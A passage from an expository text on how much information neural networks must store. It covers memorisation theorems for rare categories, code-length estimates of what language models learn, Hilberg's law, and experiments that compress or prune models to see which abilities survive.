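X is the set of n training examples of up to d bits each, P is a full description of the data source, M is the trained model, and c is a constant. The left side is the number of bits that the model reveals about the training examples to someone who already knows P. Someone who knows P could do the task without the model, so these bits are irrelevant to the task. The theorem holds for every kind of model and training method.

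One task is a simplified version of predicting text. There are 1,000 equally common categories, each with its own secret string of 1,000 random bits. A training example consists of a category and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random place, with one bit in ten flipped. A test question consists of a category and another noisy beginning, and the model has to predict the next bit. With 1,000 training examples, about 368 categories appear exactly once.

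The proof treats learning as a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sees the training examples and sends Bob one message, which is the trained model. Bob sees the message and a test question, but not the training examples.
2. To come close to the best possible accuracy, the players have to do well on the categories that Alice saw once.
3. Bob's question may be about any bit of a string. If he can nearly always give the bit that Alice saw, he could answer the question for each position in turn and rebuild Alice's whole example. The message must therefore contain nearly all of it. The examples average about 500 bits, so 368 of them take about 184,000 bits.
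4. Alice can't tell which bits were flipped, so her message includes the errors. Someone who knew the secret strings would still need 0.469 bits per position to learn where the errors are, the same as for one flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 86,000 of the 184,000 bits therefore record noise.

In their other task, each example is a long string of bits labeled with its category. A category fixes a small share of the bits, and a coin flip decides each of the others. With 1,000 categories and strings of 10,000 bits, the theorem applies when each category fixes about 350 bits. Two examples of the same category then agree on about 5,170 bits, while unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. This difference is barely enough to match a new string to the right category out of 1,000.

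A learner that has seen one example of a category can't tell which 350 bits matter. If it keeps only a quarter of the string to save space, the expected surplus of matching bits falls from about 170 to 43. The number of matches then varies by about 25 by chance, so some of the 999 wrong categories will often match better than the right one. Brown and colleagues prove that any accurate learner, however it summarizes the examples, must keep a constant fraction of each one, even though about 96% of the bits are irrelevant.

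They also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on data of this kind. By querying a trained model, without access to its weights, they recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in examples that were the only ones in their category.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem guarantees that a learner stores noise only if its accuracy is very close to optimal. In the text task with these numbers, even the best learner gets at least about a third of the questions wrong. By Brown and colleagues' formula, a learner whose error is one percentage point higher must still store about 107,000 bits, but the formula no longer guarantees that any of them are noise. If the error is 1.2 points higher, that guarantee fails for strings of any length. Real learners may store more than the formula requires, but the theorem doesn't show that a good but not near-optimal model must contain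 irrelevant details.

The categories must also have few examples. If the learner in the labelling task sees 20 examples of a category, the chance that even one irrelevant bit is the same in all of them is less than 2%. It can then identify the bits that matter and store 20 of them, with their positions, in about 290 bits. Another category would match all 20 in only about one in a million cases. The model is therefore long because the learner has too little data. A much shorter model exists for the same task, but the learner can find it only with more examples.

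When categories are equally common, collecting more data soon removes the need to memorise. If the learner in either task had 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, fewer than one category on average would appear exactly once. A long tail prevents this, because a larger sample includes categories that were too rare to appear in the smaller one. The theorem does not require a long tail, but without one it requires about as many examples as categories.

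Brown and colleagues also assume the categories are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They believe a weaker result would hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell them apart. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets.

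Later work studies similar conditions. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) concludes from this line of research that memorisation seems necessary when examples have many yes-or-no features and only one example is relevant. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can be useful beyond their own category, because a model can combine rare features it learned separately. If so, it is harder to classify a stored example as either a fact or part of a general ability.

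The theorems imply that compressing a model too far must lower its accuracy, because a compressed model can't contain more information than its length. Feldman predicts that the loss will be greatest for rare groups, and cites experiments on compressed models that found this pattern. Removing memorised content from a trained model should likewise do the most damage to whatever the model learned from rare examples.

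### Grammar and rare facts in natural data

Natural text resembles both constructions. Like the strings in the random hierarchy model, sentences contain parts that can replace each other, such as "sofa" and "couch", and the same ways of combining words recur in millions of sentences. The choice of words is arbitrary, so a model has to store it, but the model can reuse what it stores for every sentence that contains those words.

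The model leaves out much of what makes language difficult. Its expansions are never ambiguous, whereas an English reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether "bank" means a company or the side of a river. All its rules are equally common and have no exceptions. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors and unequal frequencies to later versions. Nobody knows how many rules a realistic version would need, so the 1.3 megabytes of the larger grammar can't be used as an estimate for English.

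Facts about particular people, places and things are more like the rare categories. Lillicrap and Kording's balloons are a fairly common example, and a minor poet's birthplace is a rarer one. Nobody can work out the birthplace from the rest of the text, so a model has to store it to answer questions about it. Photographs also contain many unusual objects and viewpoints. Larger collections keep adding rare facts, so this part of a model can grow with the training data, whereas a grammar stays the same length however many strings it produces.

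But rare facts in natural data are seldom as independent as the theorems assume. Someone who knows a hundred species of birds can guess that a new one has feathers, lays eggs and probably flies, and only has to remember how it differs. A poet was probably born in a country where people speak the language of the poems. Each connection reduces the number of bits a model has to store. Widely known facts also appear many times in different words, which lets a model separate the fact from the wording, just as 20 examples reveal which bits matter in the labelling task.

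Rare facts support the messy-world argument better than the size of image or chess networks does, because here the data themselves require a long model. They provide weaker support for the claim that such a model must be impossible to understand, since a long list of unrelated facts can be as readable as the table of 1,000 names.

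## How many bits a language model learns from text

Researchers can estimate how many bits of rules and rare facts a language model learns from natural text, even though nobody can list them all. They find a short code from which the model can be rebuilt and measure the code's length. The estimates are a small fraction of the model's stored size, but they keep rising as the model trains on more text.

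### Why rounding the weights is a poor measure

The usual way to shrink a trained language model is quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few values. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods use 4 bits per parameter or fewer, with only a minor loss in performance. The size of the quantised model still depends on the number of weights, not on how much the model has learned.

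Suppose someone trains a network with a billion parameters on ten sentences. Rounding each weight to 4 bits leaves 4 billion bits, and rounding to 1 bit, the minimum, leaves 1 billion. But anyone could rebuild the network from the training program, the random seed and the ten sentences, which together take up a few kilobytes.

The method behind the area under the loss curve, in which a sender transmits the training data using the network's own predictions, avoids this problem but brings in another. The expected length of its code is

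sum over steps t of [ H(X_t) + KL(P* ‖ P_t) ]

X_t is the piece of data at step t, P* gives the true probabilities, and P_t is the network at that step. H(X_t) is the entropy of the data. The other term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode outcomes from one distribution with the predictions of another:

KL(Q ‖ P) = sum over outcomes x of Q(x) × log( Q(x) / P(x) )

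For text, the entropy of the data makes up most of the code length. At 4 bits per token, 2 billion tokens take 8 billion bits, while 100 million parameters take 3.2 billion bits even at 32 bits each. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks of this size on 2 billion tokens, the code was longer than the uncompressed weights. The area under the loss curve leaves out the bits needed to encode the data, but nobody can decode a network from it.

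### Coding only the teacher's choices

Qiu and colleagues remove the cost of the data by giving up the real training text. Any text that is typical enough would train an equally good network, so the network can write its own, and the code only has to steer it. This is the student-and-teacher method that Finzi and colleagues used as their more rigorous estimate, and it works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student, and with the same random seed.
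2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text from its current predictions. Both sides can produce the same series because they share the seed.
3. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network that is training on real text. The sender compares each candidate's probability under the teacher and the student, and picks one by a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's probabilities.
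4. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate.
5. Both sides train the student on that batch and go back to step 2.

At the end the receiver has the trained student, without having seen the teacher or any real text.

For example, suppose each batch is one word. The student assigns "cat" and "dog" a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher assigns them 3/4 and 1/4. A rule accepts every "cat" and one "dog" in three. Out of six candidates, it accepts three cats and one dog on average, which matches the teacher's ratio. The divergence is 3/4 × log(3/2) + 1/4 × log(1/2), or about 0.19 bits, whereas sending a particular word using the student's predictions would take 1 bit. If the teacher and the student assigned the same probabilities, the first candidate would always be accepted and the choice would carry no information.

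More efficient rules come close to the divergence on large batches. Qiu and colleagues prove that each message takes at most 2 log(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits more than the divergence on average. Their batches contained over 100,000 tokens, so this overhead hardly matters, and the code length is

L ≈ sum over steps t of KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)

with Q_t for the teacher and P_t for the student.

A good teacher predicts slightly better than the student. Any difference between their predictions adds bits, but a teacher with the same predictions as the student could not improve it. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps to reduce random fluctuations. At intervals they also replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train this copy on real text until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were.

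Measuring the code's length is much easier than sending the code. Researchers can draw the student's batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. A sender would have to search roughly 2^KL candidates for each batch, where KL is the divergence in bits, and no computer could do that for a divergence of 1,000 bits. Splitting the batches into small blocks shortens the search but lengthens the code.

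### About one bit per parameter

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks of 100 million parameters, using two collections of web pages and a large set of small images. The code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than coding the real data. All the networks had code lengths below 4 bits per parameter.

Developers often train a language model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Models trained this way needed roughly 1 bit per parameter, so they learned about one bit for every 20 tokens. Excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law with model size, so the total number of bits rose more slowly than the number of parameters.

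Qiu and colleagues compared networks of up to a billion parameters on one of the web collections, and the larger ones needed fewer bits to reach the smallest network's final loss. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they need fewer corrections from the teacher. Groups of two, four or eight networks that averaged their predictions also needed fewer bits than a single network to reach the same loss, despite having more parameters in total.

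This is a problem for anyone who judges a model's complexity by its size. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because decoding a larger network takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues think small models might compress further if a larger network helped encode their training data.

Repeating the same text made the models less compressible. A network's code kept growing over many passes through the same 100 million tokens. The extra bits presumably record details of those documents, because repeated passes add no new examples of how people write. Qiu and colleagues also used the code to calculate an upper limit on the loss for new text. There are few short codes, so a network with a short code is unlikely to have matched its training text by luck. The limit was lowest after about one pass through the text, and further passes raised it.

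The code describes the student, which is close to the teacher but not identical to it. Measuring an existing model therefore requires training a student to imitate it, and the student will lose some of the model's ability. The measured length is also an upper bound, because a better series of teachers would probably shorten the code, and the method still counts anything the student learned early and later forgot.

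The code also does not help anyone understand the model. It is a long series of candidate numbers, and the only way to use them is to repeat the training, which reproduces the weights.

### Text, chess and pictures

Researchers can compare how much structure different kinds of data put into a network by using a code that depends on neither the number of weights nor the randomness of the data. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 5 billion tokens of each kind. Random strings and endlessly repeating strings left little information in the networks, pictures left a substantial amount, and text left the most.

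Finzi and colleagues made a similar comparison of text, chess games from Lichess and small pictures, using the same number of tokens and the same computing budget for each, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most structural information, followed by chess. The pictures had the most information in total but the least structure, and over 99% of their information was random.

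These rankings depend on how one divides data into tokens. In these experiments, a token is a character of text or of a chess record, or a single pixel, and there is no reason to treat a character and a pixel as equivalent. When Finzi and colleagues extrapolated to a trillion tokens from published loss curves, replacing pixels with symbols from a learned list greatly raised the estimate for images. They suggest that the network could then model mainly what the picture showed. The estimate for text was still the highest. Video had less structure than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar.

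The ranking fits the messy-world argument better for text than for pictures, since a model leaves out most of the bits in a picture.

Learning more structure may also help models on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, favouring the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest. These models had higher estimated structural information and did better on other tasks than models trained with ordinary sampling. This doesn't show that the extra structural information caused the improvement, since the selection also changed what the models read.

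### How precisely the weights must be set

Another way to judge how much a network has learned is to ask how far someone can move its weights before its predictions get worse. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to description length through a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ. They consider all settings of the weights near the trained ones that raise the loss by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region behaves like

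V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c and m don't depend on ε. To point out a region of volume V to someone takes about log 1/V bits, so the main cost of describing the weights is λ × log 1/ε. Three imaginary networks with two weights, x and y, show how this works when ε is one millionth:

| Rise in loss | Region where it stays below ε | λ | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 20 |
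| x² | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 5 |

If every weight matters separately, as in the top row, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower if some weights have no effect or if the loss has a flat bottom.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code for n independent examples can be only about λ log n bits longer than a code based on the true probabilities. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces those probabilities exactly. For the biased coin, λ is 1/2, so the extra length for a million flips is about 10 bits, as before.

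They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each copy's weights more and more coarsely until its loss rose by 0.5. That is a large rise, but other limits gave similar results. Over much of the training, the estimated λ was linearly related to how finely the weights had to be stored, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Both increased during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned.

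This is good evidence that the two quantities rise and fall together, but it doesn't give a reliable count of bits. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values.

### The total keeps growing

If λ is fixed, doubling the data adds only λ bits to the model. The model of the coin gains half a bit each time the number of flips doubles, and a language model gains much more when its data doubles.

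In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of many language models. If the model is so large that its size is no longer a limit, the formula is

L(D) = E + (D₀ / D)^b

D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however much text the model sees, and D₀ and b are constants. Finzi and colleagues estimate the structural information, S, from the area between this curve and its final level:

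S ≈ ∫₀ᴰ [ (D₀/u)^b − (D₀/D)^b ] du

= D₀^b × [ D^(1−b) / (1−b) − D^(1−b) ]

= (b / (1−b)) × D₀^b × D^(1−b)

D is both the number of tokens the model trains on and the number it has to encode. Making the two equal gives the shortest total code when computation is unlimited. Suppose the model has trained on u tokens and training on one more lowers its loss slightly. The lower final loss adds a thin strip of length u to the area, so the model's description grows by u times the drop in loss. The code for the D tokens shrinks by D times the same drop. Further training therefore shortens the total code until u reaches D.

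Hoffmann and colleagues found b = 0.28 and D₀^b = 410.7, measuring the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a trillion tokens,

S ≈ 0.389 × 410.7 × (10¹²)^0.72 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁰ nats ≈ 1.0 × 10¹¹ bits

The structure in the text amounts to about 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. At an estimated irreducible loss (E) of 1.69 nats per token, the same text also contains about 2.7 × 10¹² bits of random information, so structure is 3.6% of the total.

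Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they had reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' published graphs. They found a steeper curve, with b = 0.366, D₀^b = 2,085 and E = 1.82. The two fits give these estimates:

| Training tokens | S with the 2022 fit | Share of all information | S with the 2024 fit | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits | 6.1% | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits | 5.3% |
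| 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10¹¹ bits | 3.6% | 7.1 × 10¹⁰ bits | 2.5% |
| 10 trillion | 5.3 × 10¹¹ bits | 2.0% | 3.0 × 10¹¹ bits | 1.1% |

Doubling the text multiplies S by 2^0.72, or about 1.65, with the original constants and by about 1.55 with the later ones. The model learns less from each new token than from the one before, so the share of structure falls, but S has no upper limit under either fit.

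The total number of bits learned can grow while the number of bits per parameter falls. If tokens and parameters increase in proportion, the original constants imply that the total grows as N^0.72, where N is the number of parameters, and that bits per parameter fall as N^−0.28. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with a code that is decodable in principle.

The estimated amount of structure, S, grows more slowly when computation is scarce. Finzi and colleagues calculate that it then rises roughly as the computing budget to the power 0.19, so ten times the budget gives about 1.5 times as much structure.

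The figure of 10¹¹ bits is probably several times too high, like most estimates from the area under the loss curve. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that such an estimate is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. However, they tested the result on small photographs, and their proof requires a network that fits nearly all of its training labels. A language model trained on its text in a single pass does not come close to fitting it that well.

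An error by a constant factor would not change the rate of growth, but the exponent is uncertain, and published values vary widely between studies and sometimes within a single study. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) cites an earlier fit by Kaplan and colleagues with an exponent of only 0.095, which would multiply S by 1.87 with each doubling.

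### Hilberg's conjecture

If the growth comes from the text rather than from the way networks learn, it should also appear in the statistics of text. Hilberg proposed a law of this kind in 1990, after re-examining measurements that Claude Shannon had made around 1950. Dębowski (2011) recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* that Hilberg saw about a dozen points lying on a fairly straight line and guessed that the entropy of n characters of text grows as the square root of n. The points covered passages of at most about 100 characters.

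Taken literally, this would make long texts almost completely predictable, because the entropy added by each further character would shrink towards zero. Later researchers therefore allow a constant amount of new information per character or word:

H(n) ≈ h × n + A × n^β

Here h is the part that never becomes predictable, A is a constant, and β lies between 0 and 1. *L²M* (2025) shows why this weaker version keeps the important part of the conjecture. The information that two neighbouring blocks of length n share is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

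2H(n) − H(2n) ≈ A × (2 − 2^β) × n^β

The terms with h cancel, so the conjecture becomes that the information the first half of a long text gives about the second half grows without limit, as a power of the text's length.

According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), if a source has a fixed number of parameters, the information shared by neighbouring blocks of its output grows only as the logarithm of their length. For example, half of a record of coin flips helps predict the other half only by giving a more precise estimate of the coin's bias.

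After n tokens, the next one adds on average about h + βA × n^(β−1) to H(n). This has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' loss curve, with b = 1 − β. A loss exponent of 0.28 corresponds to β = 0.72, and S grows as D^0.72.

Dębowski proves a more general version of this link. If text obeys a suitable form of Hilberg's law, then as the training data grow, the removable part of the loss can't keep falling faster than the number of tokens raised to the power −(1−β). The result applies to every architecture, but it represents limits on computation only roughly and considers the worst-case stretch of test text.

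### How good the evidence is

The early evidence for Hilberg's law was thin. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* reports fits with an exponent of about 1/2 for text and 1/4 for classical music, but states that there was no clear way to verify the law for language.

Nobody can compute the true entropy of long texts, so researchers estimate it with compression programs, whose results can be misleading. *Hilberg Exponents* describes tests in which the Lempel-Ziv method gave roughly a power law both for text and for a source with a fixed number of quantities. Estimates from another code, the switch distribution, grew as a power law for text but only logarithmically for the simpler source.

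The broadest evidence comes from a compression method called prediction by partial matching, which predicts each symbol from the few before it. Dębowski cites studies in which this method gave an exponent of about 0.8 on collections of up to a billion tokens. The exponent was similar across very different languages and across alphabetic and ideographic scripts.

A β of 0.8 fits poorly with the newer loss curves. It would limit the exponent of the loss to at most 0.2, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28 and the refit gave 0.366. The compression program may overestimate β because it learns slowly, and the extra bits it uses while learning get mixed up with the structure of the text. The studies also used very different amounts and kinds of text, so a single exponent may not describe all of them.

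The evidence supports growth over the range researchers have measured, which includes the amounts of text used to train large models. No finite collection of text can prove that the growth goes on forever, because a source with a huge but fixed number of facts would look the same as an unlimited one until a reader had met most of them.

### An endless supply of facts

Dębowski attributes such growth to texts continually referring to an unlimited stock of facts. The simplest illustration is an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each statement in it consists of a question number, k, and the yes-or-no answer to that question. Coin flips determine all the answers in advance, and the answers never change. Question k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^α for some α above 1, which is a version of Zipf's law.

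An answer gives a reader one bit of new information the first time it appears and none after that, because the reader can remember it. The number of different questions in n statements grows as n^(1/α), so the learnable information does too. α has to be about 1.39 to match the exponent of 0.72. New questions then appear more and more slowly but never run out.

With this α, about 28% of the questions seen so far have appeared at least twice, and the area formula gives an S of one bit for each of these. S excludes questions that have appeared only once, but a learner of the kind Feldman describes would store their answers too, so its network would hold more than S.

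Dębowski's theorem about facts and words extends the idea beyond this artificial source. It compares three rates of growth as a text gets longer:

number of independent facts a reader can infer ≤ information shared by neighbouring blocks ≤ number of distinct word-like strings

If texts describe an unlimited stock of facts, and the number of facts a reader can infer grows as a power of the text's length, then the shared information and the vocabulary must grow at least that fast. The vocabulary here consists of word-like strings that a compression program identifies without a dictionary.

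The theorem doesn't work in the other direction. We would expect an endless supply of facts to make the vocabulary and the shared information grow, but something else could make either of them grow. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) counts the word-like strings in Shakespeare's plays and finds that the number rises in steps, roughly as a power law. It suggests that the number of inferable facts may grow the same way, but it can't count those facts directly. It also notes that the inequality can be strict, so the shared information can grow faster than the facts.

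Dębowski points out that new, arbitrary word forms could produce Hilberg's law without any growing knowledge of the world. Nothing about a flower determines the letters in its name, so a model has to store the spelling of every new surname, chemical or village, even if it learns nothing else about them. New words and growing knowledge could both explain the law if the vocabulary and the other facts hold similar amounts of information.

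Under both explanations, the model is long, but it need not be complicated. Dębowski uses the Santa Fe process to show that a source can need a large memory without having a complex structure.

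## Facts, reasoning and in-context learning under compression

If rare facts take up much of a language model's length, its other abilities may need far fewer bits. Researchers have tested this mostly by damaging trained models and checking which abilities fail first. Pruning sets some weights to zero, while quantisation rounds all of them. Low-rank editing splits a table of weights into a sum of simple components and deletes some of those components. An ability survives the damage if the model stays about as accurate on tasks that need it.

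### Recalling facts and using a prompt

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters to compare fact recall with in-context learning, a model's use of information in its prompt. The models had to answer closed-book questions from their weights alone, while open-book questions came with a passage containing the answer. In a third test, the passage gave a made-up answer, and the model had to repeat it instead of the true one.

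The last group of tests required no factual knowledge. Each prompt contained 32 lists of four whole numbers, each with a label, and the model had to label a new list. A randomly chosen rule determined the labels, so the model could not have learned them from its training text.

| Task | Weights removable before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30% to 40% |
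| Open-book questions | 50% to 60% |
| Repeating a made-up answer | 70% |
| Labelling lists of numbers | 60% to 70% |

Harder versions of the labelling tests, with longer lists, gave the same result, so it was not simply due to the tests being too easy. Separately trained models of different sizes also showed the pattern. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, while 6.7 billion parameters were enough for open-book questions.

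Jin and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while one small set of weights can serve as a learning procedure for many in-context tasks. The test with made-up answers supports this less strongly than the other tests do, because losing facts may itself raise the score. A model that has lost the true answer has less in its weights that conflicts with the passage. Pruning sometimes improved the score on this test, by 9.7% for one model.

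### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, chose what to delete more carefully, using the curvature of the loss. The curvature in a given direction measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move that way. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with its own direction in the weights. If each direction has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and 0 for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages first and leave shared mechanisms in place.

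They wrote each table of weights W as a sum of components:

W = sum over i, j of C_ij × u_i v_jᵀ

Here v_j is a pattern in a layer's input, u_i is a pattern in how the loss responds to the layer's output, and C_ij is the strength of the connection between them. The curvature of a component is approximately λ_i × μ_j, where λ_i and μ_j measure the average strengths of u_i and v_j. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public, the researchers kept the most curved components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

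| Ability | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Open-book questions | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

The edited model lost much more accuracy on less common facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but its accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

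The edit raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.26 bits per token. By contrast, editing an image network trained on data with 10% wrong labels raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. It also cut the share of those wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. At least some of what the network had stored was therefore of no use for its task.

### Long reasoning is more fragile

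These results suggest that reasoning compresses well, but the logic problems were short. Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, give a more mixed picture. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1 and of smaller models trained on its outputs. One of these had 70 billion parameters:

| Version | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Logic (FOLIO) | Order of events | Closed-book questions (MuSiQue) |
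|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% | 13.3% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 66.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 10.3% |
| Rounded to 3 bits | 46.7% | 71.8% | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| Half the weights pruned | 23.3% | 71.6% | 97.6% | 6.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. Rounding the weights to 3 bits kept 71% of the mathematics score and 35% of the closed-book score, which fits the usual finding that reasoning survives compression better than knowledge. Pruning reversed the order, keeping 36% of the mathematics score and 50% of the closed-book score. Both tests are imperfect. The closed-book test, MuSiQue, requires several steps of reasoning as well as facts. Answers on the mathematics test, AIME, are whole numbers up to 999, so a damaged model gains almost nothing by guessing, whereas guessing can raise its score on the logic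 problems.

Mild quantisation seems harmless for long reasoning too. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 4-bit weights as lossless. But it finds that harsher rounding does more damage on difficult problems and to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying solutions to imitate.

One possible reason is that errors add up. If damage causes an error in 1% of steps, and any error ruins the answer, a 5-step solution succeeds 95% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. But length alone need not be a problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of simple deductions about meaningless symbols. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps, whereas a 1% error rate per step would have reduced accuracy to 53% at 64 steps. At 128 steps, one reasoning model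 with 8 billion parameters fell to 70%, but all five models that answer without lengthy reasoning still got every chain right.

Each step in those chains follows from the one before, but a model working on a competition problem also has to choose which approach to try and when to stop. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that quantisation interferes with these choices. Rounding weights to 3 bits with one method reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average solution from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 failures, the quantised model had written the correct answer and then abandoned it, which the original model did 19 times.

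Lotfi and colleagues ran the original and the rounded model on identical text and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most where the original model was already uncertain, and for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". They differed least for mathematical symbols and formatting. When the researchers lowered the scores of 50 such words as the model generated text, the number of abandoned answers fell by up to 58%.

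So part of the drop in accuracy is not due to a reduced ability to solve the problems. But failures of other kinds also rose, from 53 to 126, so stopping too late is not the whole explanation. Which abilities survive also depends on the type of damage, and no single ranking of abilities by robustness fits both experiments. Deleting flat directions spoiled calculations but left short logical arguments intact, while coarse rounding disrupted the course of the argument and changed the mathematical symbols least.

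### Surviving damage and having a short description

An ability can survive pruning without having a short description. For example, a model could store the same random string of 1,000 bits in three places. It would still have the string after losing any one copy, but no code for the string would be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Conversely, a short program stored only once can fail when a single bit changes.

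Both kinds of mismatch may be present in the curvature experiment. The name of a country's largest city is as arbitrary as the name of a company's chief executive, so it should take roughly as many bits to store. It probably survived better because the training text repeats it more often, so the model could have stored several copies of it or encoded it in widely shared directions. Arithmetic shows the opposite mismatch, since addition takes only a few lines of code but the edited model lost more of its arithmetic than of its facts.

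Merullo and colleagues do not know why arithmetic is so fragile. The deleted directions may have held memorised sums, which is closer to the view that models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Or they may have held a precise mechanism that few inputs use, which would fit the evidence that language models add numbers by representing them on circles.

Pruning does provide an upper limit on length. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With 60% of its weights set to zero, the remaining values take about 10.4 gigabytes, and a list of which weights remain takes another 1.6. In-context learning and everything else that survived pruning therefore fit into about 12 gigabytes. That is a very loose limit for the ability to label lists of numbers, since an ordinary program for finding a linear rule would fit on a page.

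### Thirteen parameters

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular task, can work with far fewer adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) restricted fine-tuning to random directions, using the method that had compressed networks for handwritten digits. Adjusting 200 numbers brought the language model RoBERTa to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answers yes would be right on about two thirds of the pairs in that dataset.

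Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and changed each table of weights W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the strongest components of W, and the P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, which many layers share. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the minimum for LoRA, the standard method for small updates, at about 2.5 million parameters on a model of this size.

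The training data were 7,500 school-level word problems. In the main experiment, the model wrote four attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning made attempts with the right final answer more likely. Adjusting 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 numbers raised it to 95%. When the model learned by imitating given solutions instead, updates of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

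Morris and colleagues explain the gap by the information the model must absorb under each method. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates only whether the answer was right. A written solution carries far more information, most of it about wording, and the training procedure cannot separate the wording from the mathematics.

The 26 bytes probably do not contain the ability to reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. Another of their results also supports this. In a different test setup, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on the same kind of word problem, so much of the rise from 76% may reflect the form of the answers. Harder problems still showed a real gain. Across six sets of mathematics problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score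 from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2%.

The improvement also depends heavily on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjusted parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, though Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Larger models needed smaller updates than smaller models did.

In terms of description length, the result is

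bits for the tuned model ≤ bits for the original model + 208 + c

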